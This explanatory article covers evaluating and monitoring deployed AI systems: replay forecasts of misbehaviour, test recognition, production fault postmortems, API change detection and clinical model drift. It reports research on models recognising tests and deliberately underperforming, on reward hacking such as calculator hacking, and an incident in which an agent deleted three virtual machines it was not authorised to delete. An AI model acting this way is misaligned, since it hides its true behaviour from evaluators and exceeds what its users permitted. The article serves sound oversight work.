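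For a large service, this limit still allows many failures. If 500 million people each sent ChatGPT a single message in a week, a rate of 3 per 100,000 would mean 15,000 bad replies. To lower the limit to one in ten million, the team would need to replay 30 million conversations without finding a failure. A sample of one million would have only about a 10 percent chance of containing a failure that rare. OpenAI does not expect its replays to measure anything that happens less often than once in 200,000 messages, and it still relies on red teaming and targeted tests for rare disasters.

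The rule also assumes that the grader catches every case and that the environment reproduces the fault. If the grader misses half the cases, the limit doubles from 3 to 6 per 100,000. If the environment fails to reproduce seven in eight cases, the limit rises from 3 to 24, and the GPT-5.4 replay missed at least that share of calculator hacking. OpenAI has since changed the software, so this figure may not apply to GPT-5.6 Sol. But a count of zero is convincing only if the same setup finds the behaviour in a model known to have it.

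For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues assumed that the auditor looking for unknown misbehaviour would recognise a new kind only if at least ten cases appeared in the sample, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. Under those assumptions, a clean audit of 700,000 real conversations ruled out new kinds more common than 2.9 per 100,000. The rule of three, which assumes that a single case is enough for detection, would have given a limit of 0.4 per 100,000.

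### Models that recognise tests

A test can greatly understate how often a model misbehaves if the model recognises that it is being tested. For example, a coding agent might take a forbidden shortcut in 1 percent of the tasks it treats as real and in 0.1 percent of those it treats as tests. If it recognises 99 percent of tests, the measured rate will be about 0.11 percent, roughly a ninth of the rate on tasks it treats as real.

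The error can also go the other way. A model may do something harmful because it has concluded that nobody in the scenario is real, or it may deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI describe an experiment on deliberate underperformance in their March 2026 article on "metagaming", their term for reasoning about grading or oversight outside the task itself. They told o3, an earlier OpenAI model, that a high score would stop its release. The released version misbehaved in about 11 percent of runs.

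During a phase of training meant to improve o3's abilities, the share of safety tests in which the model wrote that it was probably being tested for alignment rose from 2 to about 21 percent. The training tasks included no safety tests, and OpenAI did not set out to teach o3 to recognise tests.

Many models can tell tests from real use when asked. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 transcripts and asked which came from tests. Given one test and one real conversation, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple classifier that could separate test prompts from real ones by reading a model's internal activity instead of asking it. This worked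 in all six models tested.

A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya point to earlier experiments in which o3's thoughts about being tested did change how often it misbehaved. The effect probably varies with the model and the test, which makes it hard to correct a score for it. One outside evaluator declined to give any assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the tests.

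Replay removes most of the clues that a conversation is a test, because real people wrote the messages. Williams and colleagues measured this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test, and they used other models to search GPT-5.2's written reasoning for remarks about alignment tests and for metagaming.

| Sign that the model recognises a test | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Traditional tests |
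|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy labels the conversation a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| Reasoning mentions a test of alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–27% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning shows metagaming | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

The model could recognize the traditional tests by their exam-style questions or requests for a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations that it mistook for tests came from people trying out ChatGPT or asking for help with schoolwork.

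OpenAI's summary also suggests that models cannot distinguish replayed conversations from real ones, which the table does not establish. The copy of GPT-5.2 had to choose between "test" and "real", and it called about 5 percent of each group tests. Nobody showed it a replayed chat next to a real one and asked which was which. GPT-5.2 was also continuing its own conversations, whereas a candidate continues conversations in which another model wrote the earlier replies.

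Li and colleagues found that real conversations looked more or less like tests to other models depending on which model had written the replies. Replacing up to nine of the last messages did not remove this effect. They did not test whether a candidate model would notice traces of the original model during a replay and behave differently, but the possibility will matter more as models get better at recognising tests.

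### Replaying the work of coding agents

Conversations are fairly easy to replay because the candidate only has to write text. Coding sessions are harder because an agent may run hundreds of commands in one task, and each result depends on files and services that have changed since the original session. As in shadow running, the developer also has to keep the candidate away from live systems.

OpenAI uses another language model to simulate the tools. When the candidate runs a command, the simulator writes a plausible result. To make the results realistic, OpenAI gives the simulator the original session, a copy of the program's code from the date of that session, a database of past commands and their results, and read-only access to network services.

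Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They showed a judging model the real ending of a session and a simulated one, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated ending 12 percent of the time with a basic simulator, and 49.5 percent of the time when the simulator had all the extra information. Guessing would give 50 percent. The team had tuned the simulator over eight rounds against versions of this judge, so another judge might do better. In the July replay of GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulated ending was picked 42 percent of the time.

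The replay indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored its employees' real use of the new model. In one incident, an employee had authorised deleting three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). The model could not find them, so it wiped three others without asking. Some of the replayed conversations came from employees who were already using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the forecast easier than one based only on conversations with the old model.

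OpenAI has kept using the method for its agents. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, an account by the analyst firm Futurum Group, reports that in a replay of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many high-severity flags as GPT-5.6 Sol.

### A version with public conversations

Outside researchers cannot use OpenAI's private conversations, so the company tested a public substitute, WildChat. It contains one million conversations from 2023 and 2024 by users who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five newer OpenAI models write new final replies for about 100,000 of these conversations.

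Replaying WildChat worked better than one might expect, given that its chats are two or three years old. In the main study, which used three of the models, estimates were off by an average factor of 2.4 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. The WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 64 percent of comparisons, compared with 50 percent by chance. They also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to the real rate.

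Some of the forecasts behind these averages were very bad, though. Sheahan and Carroll found that 95 percent of the WildChat predictions fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The errors for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools, were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two thirds of the sampled conversations contain no more than two user messages, and 3 percent contain only a greeting. An outside auditor could use WildChat to look for common faults in a chatbot, but would learn little from it about a coding agent.

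Researchers can also use public conversations to compare companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned replies. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, and the two rankings of those models almost matched. Petri uses invented scenarios about serious dangers, so the agreement may mean that ordinary chats reveal something about dangerous tendencies. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest, more cautiously, that Petri's overall scores may largely reflect ordinary faults such as made-up facts. They acknowledge that GPT-5.4 might favour other OpenAI models. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

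### Conversations and faults that replay misses

OpenAI's main study excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who do not let the company train on their data. It also excluded traffic that reaches OpenAI's models through other companies' software. The airline's chatbot would be in this last group, so the airline could learn little about its own passengers from a good forecast for ChatGPT. It could run its own replay. With 10,000 conversations a day, it would collect 100,000 in ten days, although a storm the following week could still prompt questions that appear in none of them.

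Each replay covers a single reply, so it may miss flattery that wears down a user's judgement over thirty messages without looking alarming in any one of them. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts in early experiments, but those forecasts concerned faults that a grader can see in one reply. The 20 categories do not include sycophancy, the fault that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update. The auditor might have caught it, since the GPT-4o flattery was often blatant.

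Graders also make mistakes, which matter more when the fault is rare. Suppose 10 replies in 100,000 are bad, and the grader catches nine but wrongly flags one in every 10,000 good replies. It will flag 19 replies in total, more than half of them wrongly. If the next model produces twice as many bad replies, the grader will flag 28, and the doubling will look like a rise of about 50 percent. Comparing the forecast with real use doesn't expose this problem, because the same grader produces both numbers. For several kinds of deception, the grader also relies on the model's written reasoning to tell what the model intended, and future models may reason less openly.

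OpenAI developed the method, supplied the private data, and judged the results with its own models. It published the forecasts and corrected errors that had favoured the method, which makes the study more credible, but outsiders cannot repeat it on the same conversations. There is little follow-up evidence so far. OpenAI made forecasts for GPT-5.5 by replaying conversations from GPT-5.4, then changed its software so much that it could not fairly compare the forecasts with what happened. When it released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it said it would prioritise making such comparisons possible in future reports.

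## Repeating tests on the live service

A model that passed its tests before release can later give worse answers even though nobody has changed the model. The company running it may have moved it to different chips, edited its standing instructions, or altered the software that stores earlier parts of a conversation. To catch such faults, a team repeatedly runs a fixed set of tasks through the live service and compares each score with the baseline.

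The airline should therefore send the 500 questions through the same chat window that passengers use. The airline's software adds instructions and policy passages and sends everything to the vendor. A router picks one of the vendor's servers, which may save time by reusing stored work from earlier in the conversation (caching). The model calculates a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and sampling software picks one. Running the questions on a separate copy of the model would bypass the router, the cache and the airline's software, so the score would stay at 94 percent even if one of them had a fault.

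The team should also record which server and software version handled each question, and which instructions the system was using. Without that record, engineers won't know where to look if the score drops.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published two detailed postmortems (reports on what went wrong) about faults of this kind. In both cases the company was already testing its systems, but users complained before it had recognised the problem.

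### Three faults in August and September 2025

Claude runs on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and users are supposed to get equally good answers from all of them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains how three overlapping faults prevented this.

The first was a routing error. On 5 August, the router began sending 0.8 percent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, of up to a million tokens. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread work across servers, which accidentally sent more short requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 percent of the model's requests went to the wrong servers. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

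Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some users got one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing. Anthropic began installing a fix on 4 September and finished on its own service by 16 September. The model itself was fine, so a test on a correctly configured server would not have found the problem. In response, Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on the production systems.

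The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on servers that use Google's chips. The software occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers and obvious syntax errors appeared in code. The fault affected two larger models, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, until 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until engineers rolled back the change on 2 September. Anthropic's tests missed it partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and then passes a test that grades only the final answer. The company has since added a check for unexpected characters before deployment, which is simple to run because software can detect a stray Thai character without a correct answer to compare against.

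The history of the third fault began in December 2024, when engineers noticed that the software for Google's chips sometimes dropped the most probable token. Parts of the calculation used different numerical precision, so they could rank different tokens highest. The engineers added a workaround, and in late August 2025 they replaced it with what they thought was a proper fix. Removing the workaround exposed another bug, in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. This method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain models and certain numbers of requests processed together.

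This made the bug very hard to reproduce. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the outcome. Engineers rolled back the change for the small model Haiku 3.5 on 4 September. They did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September, after user reports pointed to it, and for Sonnet 4 as a precaution. Anthropic then switched to an exact but slightly less efficient method.

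Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, shows how easily a company can declare such a problem solved too early. On 9 September the company listed this bug as resolved for Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. Three days later it added that Opus 3 was affected too.

Before these faults, Anthropic relied on benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and canary releases. It now thinks it depended too heavily on noisy tests. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations in which the faults appeared, and the symptoms were too mixed to suggest a single cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routing change. The company has since developed tests that it says better distinguish working systems from broken ones, but the postmortem gives no error rates for them.

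### Three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026

The next set of faults was in the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces about a month of complaints to three changes that affected Claude Code and two related products. The changes did not affect the API, which other companies' software uses to send requests directly to the models, so a customer who reran a test set through the API would have seen no change.

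On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium. The effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it answers, and at high effort the model sometimes thought so long that the screen appeared frozen. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed with the default, and on 7 April the company reversed the change.

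Anthropic's internal tests had shown slightly worse results at medium effort, along with much shorter waits, and the company had judged the trade-off worthwhile. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* is therefore not quite right to list this among three problems that the tests failed to catch. More test tasks would have measured the loss more precisely, but they could not have shown how long users would be willing to wait for a better answer.

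The caching bug began on 26 March. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning, so that the reasons for each edit remain available to it. To make it cheaper to resume an old session, engineers wrote code to delete this reasoning once, after an hour without activity. A mistake made the software delete it again at every later turn. The model became forgetful and repetitive. Users also probably hit their usage limits sooner, because the software could no longer reuse stored work.

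The faulty code passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of software test. Staff also used the product every day without spotting the bug, partly because two unrelated changes made it hard to reproduce. A repeated test would have caught it only if at least one task included a pause of more than an hour, which would be unusual. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause and released the fix on 10 April. It now requires more of its staff to use the exact public version. When Anthropic repeated the automated review with enough of the surrounding code, a reviewer based on the new Opus 4.7 model found the bug, while one based on Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic is therefore giving the reviewer access to more code.

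On 16 April, Anthropic tried to make Claude less wordy by adding an instruction that limited it to 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no regression. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed the instructions one line at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit on 20 April.

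The drop appeared in only one of an unspecified number of tests, so it could have been due to chance, although finding it in two models makes that less likely. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's instructions. It has also promised a waiting period and a gradual rollout for any change that might make answers worse.

### How many tasks a test needs

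Suppose a coding agent solves 80 percent of its tasks, and a new instruction lowers this to 77 percent. The team wants a 5 percent significance level, meaning that a test of an unchanged system gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time. It also wants 80 percent power, meaning that the test detects a real drop of this size four times out of five. If the old and new versions each get their own random set of tasks, the number needed per version is approximately:

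n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates before and after the change, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance and power. The result is 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.177) / 0.0009, or about 2,900 tasks per version. With only 500 tasks per version, the team would detect the drop about one time in five. If Anthropic's "3 percent" meant a relative drop, from 80 to 77.6 percent, the team would need about 4,500 tasks per version.

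Because the formula squares the size of the drop, detecting a drop half as large takes roughly four times as many tasks. Faults that affect few requests are therefore very hard to find. The table applies the formula to an agent with an 80 percent success rate, using the shares of misrouted requests from August 2025. The failure rates are assumptions because Anthropic did not publish any.

| Fault | Success rate afterwards | Tasks per version |
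|---|---|---|
| Every request is slightly more likely to fail | 77% | 2,900 |
| 16% of requests are misrouted, and all of those fail | 67.2% | 180 |
| 0.8% of requests are misrouted, and all of those fail | 79.36% | 62,000 |
| 0.8% of requests are misrouted, and 60% of those still succeed | 79.84% | 980,000 |

Under these assumptions, an ordinary test on the live service could have caught the routing error at its worst, but would have had little chance of catching it in the first three weeks.

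A team can reduce the number of tasks it needs by giving both versions the same ones. This pairing removes the noise caused by differences in task difficulty, because only the tasks on which the versions disagree count. Suppose 5 percent of the tasks are solved only by the old version and 2 percent only by the new one. The difference is still three points, but the team needs only about 7.85 × 0.07 / 0.0009, or 610 tasks. With the same amount of disagreement, the 62,000 tasks in the table would fall to about 13,000. If success on each task were pure luck, though, the versions would disagree on about a third of the tasks, and pairing would not reduce the number of tasks needed.

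Testing each type of server separately helps much more with a routing fault. In the last row of the table, misrouted requests succeed 60 percent of the time instead of 80. A team that sent its tasks straight to the wrong type of server would need about 80 tasks to detect this drop, compared with 980,000 through the router. If it tested twenty types of server, it would need a stricter threshold to avoid frequent false alarms, which would raise the number to about 150 tasks per type, or 3,000 in all.

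The team would still have to test the right combination of server and input length. Servers built for long inputs may handle them well, so the team would have to think of sending short ones. Counting the short requests that reach those servers would be simpler and would require no grading.

Each task should also start a new conversation. When follow-up messages stay on the same server, a test that asks all 500 questions in one conversation has only about a 0.8 percent chance of reaching a faulty server. With 500 separate conversations, the chance rises to 98 percent, but only about four questions would reach a faulty server. Four bad answers would be hard to notice in the total score, so the team would need its record of which server handled each question to find them.

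A team that tests every night can also combine evidence across nights. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this kind of monitoring as a search for when a system's behaviour changed, with a trade-off between false alarms and delay. Suppose the team runs 200 tasks a night and expects 160 successes. Each night it adds any shortfall below 157 successes to a running total, or subtracts any surplus, but never lets the total fall below zero. If it raises an alert when the total passes 28, it will get a false alarm about once every three years. It will take about ten nights to detect a drop in the success rate from 80 to 77 percent, which is longer than the four days Anthropic's length instruction was live.

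### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT

Customers cannot inspect a vendor's servers, so they have to judge the system by its answers. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same tasks, including saying whether a number was prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that, in the first version of the study, GPT-4's accuracy on 500 primes fell from 97.6 to 2.4 percent.

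In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected that all the numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would get a perfect score. In their analysis, the March version called nearly every number prime and the June version called nearly every number composite, so neither could do the task. They concluded that the model's behaviour had changed but found no evidence that it had lost ability.

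The revised study includes 500 composite numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy still falls from 84.0 percent in March to 51.1 percent in June. The prompt asked the model to reason step by step. The March version wrote 638 characters on average, while the June version wrote about four, usually just "No". Without that request, the March version scored only 59.6 percent. These results partly support both sides. The March version was doing more than guessing when it reasoned, but the June version may have stopped following the instruction to reason rather than lost the ability to do the arithmetic.

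The study's coding test led to a similar argument. The June version often wrapped its code in formatting marks, which stopped the code from running. A reanalysis quoted in *GPT-4 has been severely downgraded (topic curation)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, removed the marks, and June's accepted solutions rose from 5 to 35 out of 50, compared with 26 for March.

For the airline, a change in behaviour can be as disruptive as a loss of ability. If its software expects only code or a booking number, extra formatting will break it, however good the answer is. But the repair depends on which problem occurred. If only the behaviour has changed, the airline might just need to edit a line in its prompt, and replacing the vendor would be an expensive mistake.

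OpenAI had openly labelled the March and June models as different versions, so the study could not show whether a model changed while its name stayed the same. Detecting such changes requires repeating the same tests often. *ChatLog* (2023), an early attempt, put the same questions to ChatGPT every month and, for some of them, every day.

### Detecting silent changes

Repeating a benchmark often enough to catch changes is expensive. DailyBench, a project that tested five models four times a day, cost $5 a day and stopped after 40 days. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper way to detect changes, though the method doesn't measure quality.

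Some services return the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens along with the answer. The researchers send the single letter "x", ask for one token back, and repeat this every hour. The values vary slightly even when the model is the same, partly because the server processes other customers' requests at the same time. The method therefore compares averages from two groups of requests:

S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

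In this formula, aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the earlier and later groups, and n is the number of different tokens. In laboratory tests, the researchers shuffled the responses between the groups many times. If the shuffled groups rarely produced a gap as large as the real one, the model had probably changed. The method could detect a single small training update. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for a benchmark of 100 algebra questions.

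The researchers then followed 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider offers a particular model) for more than four months. They flagged a change only when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of the changes involved models with publicly available weights (the numbers that define a trained model). They found no suspected changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

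No provider confirmed any of the changes. The researchers describe contacting four of them. xAI and Fireworks did not answer, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. At least one alert was probably trivial, because the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. An alert is a good reason to run a proper quality test, but it does not by itself mean that the service has become worse.

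Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23 percent of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. Their paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, describes a test that works without them. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely output. At the lowest randomness setting, the service sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. Even a small change to the model tends to break the tie, after which only one appears.

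The team sampled five such prompts 50 times each to establish a baseline, then sampled each one three times a day. Three samples from an even tie will all match by chance a quarter of the time, so a single prompt would often give a false alarm. If the prompts were independent, all five would do so on the same day only about once in a thousand days. The team also required a change to last at least four days. Over 23 days, they found eight lasting changes on 53 endpoints. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model.

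These methods work best when every request gets the changed model. A check that sends 15 requests a day would have encountered Anthropic's 0.8 percent routing error about once in eight days, and a single odd token would not have raised an alert. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined another test that compares the outputs of two models. When a provider replaced the advertised model in 20 percent of requests, the test detected this about 5 percent of the time, no better than its false alarm rate. Anthropic's routing error affected less than 20 percent of requests even in its worst hour.

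*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) and *API-TAIL* (2026) both test for partial substitution by comparing a service with a trusted copy of the model. An auditor needs the model's weights to make this comparison, so it would work for many open models but not for Claude. A difference from the copy may also be innocent. According to *API-TAIL*, an honest provider may use its own standing instructions or a different level of randomness, usually without documenting it.

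### Public daily trackers

Since Anthropic's first postmortem, outsiders have also set up websites that test Claude Code every day. These sites test the whole product, including its instructions and default settings, which an API test would miss. One of them, MarginLab's tracker, runs a set of coding tasks and reports the success rate, time, tool use and cost. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a news item about the site, a change has to reach about 13.8 percent to be statistically significant with 50 tasks, 4.8 percent with 350, and 2.3 percent with 1,400.

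At 50 tasks a day, these figures correspond to a day, a week and four weeks. A 3 percent drop would show up only in the four-week figures. In the four days that Anthropic's length instruction was live, such a tracker would have run about 200 tasks, enough to flag a drop of roughly 7 percent. It would probably also have missed the caching bug, unless it left its sessions idle for an hour. The lower default effort lasted almost five weeks and would have been easier to detect, if the tracker used the default setting and the loss was more than 2 or 3 percent.

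A second site, *Did They Nerf Claude?*, puts 50 difficult science questions to Claude models twice a day through Claude Code. Its operator has removed 27 results from the record. Six came from early runs with a different number of questions, and 21 came from runs in which the account reached its usage limit or part of the service failed. Removing them makes the accuracy figures easier to compare, but users would also want to know about partial failures of the service, so it would be better to publish those as a separate figure.

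Some trackers collect opinions instead of test results. *Introducing: Code Canary* (Benenson, 2026) presents a tool that lets developers rate their own coding sessions and publishes the combined ratings. Real sessions include the long pauses and unusual requests that a fixed test lacks, so ratings might have revealed the caching bug. But ratings can also shift because people's standards change.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million votes on models that had not changed. The votes come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of voters who called both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair of models. Individual voters also became harsher, so new, more critical users cannot explain the whole increase. In 2024, however,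 voters who chose a winner picked the stronger model about as often at the end as at the beginning.

Of the 18 of these unchanged models with enough votes, 17 showed a significant rise in bad verdicts, so each would have seemed to be getting worse if judged on its own. When the researchers subtracted the monthly trend in votes on other unchanged models, the average rise fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. A tracker based on ratings could make the same correction by including a model that never changes, such as an open model on the operator's own computer. Developers would have to rate both models without knowing which was which, and that is much harder to arrange in a coding tool they use every day than on a website that hides the names.

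## Detecting changes in data and accuracy

An airline can rerun its 500 questions at any time because it already has the answers. A model that predicts what will happen to a patient is harder to check, because patients change and the outcome may not be known for weeks.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model uses the patient's age, pulse, temperature and laboratory results, and the software alerts a nurse when the risk passes a threshold. Two measures describe how well the alerts work. Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis for whom the software raised an alert beforehand. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts in which the patient goes on to develop sepsis.

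### Which changes harm accuracy

Data drift is a change in the data a model receives, and its effect depends on how well the model handles each group. Suppose a hospital uses a model to detect sepsis, which is equally common at all ages. Last year, 50 percent of the hospital's patients were under 60, 30 percent were between 60 and 74, and 20 percent were 75 or older. After a nursing home opens nearby, the shares become 40, 30 and 30 percent. If the model catches 70 percent of cases in every age group, its sensitivity stays the same. If it catches 80 percent in the youngest group, 70 in the middle and 50 in the oldest, overall sensitivity falls from 71 to 68 percent. If those figures are instead 50, 70 and 80, sensitivity rises from 62 to 65 percent.

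Real models do perform better for some groups than for others. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, trained a model to find eye damage from diabetes in photographs of the retina. Its sensitivity, the share of cases needing a referral that it caught, was 79 percent among Indian patients and 50 percent among Native American patients, although the second figure comes from a group with only 261 test images. For patients who also had other conditions, sensitivity was higher than for the rest (82 against 58 percent), but overall accuracy was lower (90 against 94 percent). If a clinic began to see more such patients, the model's sensitivity would rise while its accuracy fell.

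The share of patients who develop the condition can also change, which researchers call label drift. Suppose 4 percent of patients get sepsis, the alerts catch 60 percent of them, and 17 percent of the other patients also trigger an alert. Among 1,000 patients, there are 24 correct alerts and 163 false ones, so 13 percent of alerts are correct (the positive predictive value). If only 2 percent get sepsis, there are 12 correct alerts and 167 false ones, and the positive predictive value drops below 7 percent. The model distinguishes patients with sepsis from those without it as well as before, but nurses now answer about 14 false alerts for each correct one instead of seven.

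Concept drift, in which the same inputs come to predict different outcomes, is more dangerous. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model that learned to predict death from COVID-19 before there were vaccines. After vaccination became common, it would have greatly overestimated the risk.

The most common measure of accuracy, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), might barely change in such a case. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition gets a higher score than one who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If vaccination halves everybody's risk, the patients stay in the same order, so AUROC hardly changes even though every predicted risk is now twice as high as it should be. To detect this, the hospital has to check calibration, meaning whether about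 20 percent of the patients with a predicted risk of 20 percent become ill.

Finally, the data can change even if the patients stay the same. *Evaluation and Monitoring* (2026), a handbook chapter on AI in academic medical centres, lists failures in the data pipeline as a separate form of drift. Suppose the laboratory starts reporting lactate, a warning sign of sepsis, in different units, so that a result of 36 becomes 4. The model treats the 4 as very low and no longer raises an alert. This is the easiest kind of drift to repair, and a simple check for implausible values would probably catch it on the first day.

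### Late outcomes and treated patients

Comparing a model's predictions with what happened can show whether it has become less accurate, but only once the outcomes are known. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied a model that predicts every day whether a patient will die in hospital within the next two weeks. Each day's predictions can't be fully scored until those two weeks have passed. If a fault begins on 1 March and the hospital needs four weeks of predictions to confirm it, it can't do so before 11 April, even if the records are complete immediately.

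Some outcomes are never recorded. The Toronto data that Subasri and colleagues used did not include deaths after discharge, so a patient who went home and died two days later counted as a survivor. If a hospital started sending patients home earlier, its recorded deaths could fall and the model would appear to overestimate the risk.

A useful model also changes the outcomes it predicts. Suppose 100 patients are on their way to developing sepsis. The software raises 300 alerts, 60 of them for these patients, so its sensitivity is 60 percent and its positive predictive value is 20 percent. Doctors treat the 60 early and prevent sepsis in 20 of them. The records now contain 80 cases, of which the alerts caught 40. Sensitivity appears to have dropped to 50 percent and positive predictive value to 13 percent, because the cases doctors prevented now count as false alarms. If the hospital retrains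 the model on these records, it may learn to rate patients like those 20 as low risk.

Treatment can also have the opposite effect and raise the measured accuracy. Under Sepsis-3, a widely used clinical definition, a patient must have a suspected infection and signs of organ failure. Researchers who work from hospital records typically count an infection as suspected when a doctor has ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to do both can therefore add a sepsis case to the records, which makes the alert count as correct.

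One solution is to run the model silently (the shadow running described earlier), so that its scores cannot influence treatment. This works well before release, but afterwards the hospital would have to withhold alerts about some patients, which is hard to justify if the alerts help. Another solution is to count only the predictions made before a doctor first reacted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. This avoids crediting the model for what the doctor already suspected, but it doesn't correct for the cases that treatment prevented.

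Because outcomes are late or unreliable, teams often monitor a system's inputs and predictions instead. Naveed and colleagues describe changes in both as proxies for accuracy. Teams can measure these changes the same day, but as the nursing home example shows, the changes may be only weakly related to accuracy.

### The population stability index

A common way to measure a change in one input is the population stability index (PSI). The team divides the input into categories and compares each category's share now with its share in the baseline:

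PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the expected share of category i, aᵢ is the actual share, and ln is the natural logarithm. For the hospital's three age groups:

- Under 60: (0.40 − 0.50) × ln(0.40 / 0.50) = 0.022
- 60 to 74: (0.30 − 0.30) × ln(0.30 / 0.30) = 0
- 75 or older: (0.30 − 0.20) × ln(0.30 / 0.20) = 0.041

The sum is about 0.06. Every term is zero or positive, so a rise in one category cannot cancel a fall in another. If a category is empty in either period, the formula cannot be computed, and teams usually merge that category with a neighbouring one.

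A popular rule of thumb treats a population stability index (PSI) below 0.1 as minor and one above 0.25 as serious, regardless of the number of patients. With three categories, a large baseline and 200 new patients a week, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.01, and it would produce a PSI of 0.06 or more less than once in 500 weeks. With 20 new patients a week, chance alone produces an average of about 0.1. A hospital following the rule would therefore miss a real change if it had 200 new patients a week, and would investigate random variation if it had 20.

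PSI also doesn't take the model into account. It is 0.06 for the new nursing home whether the model's sensitivity falls, rises or stays the same. It is zero when vaccination cuts the risk of death but the recorded symptoms stay the same.

### The cumulative-sum chart

When outcomes arrive, the hospital can plot them on a control chart, which shows a figure over time and the limits of its normal range. According to *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022), a carefully designed chart keeps false alarms below a chosen rate while detecting important changes as early as possible.

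The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, suits small changes that persist. The earlier example of a team that added up its nightly shortfalls was one. The formula is:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − μ − k)

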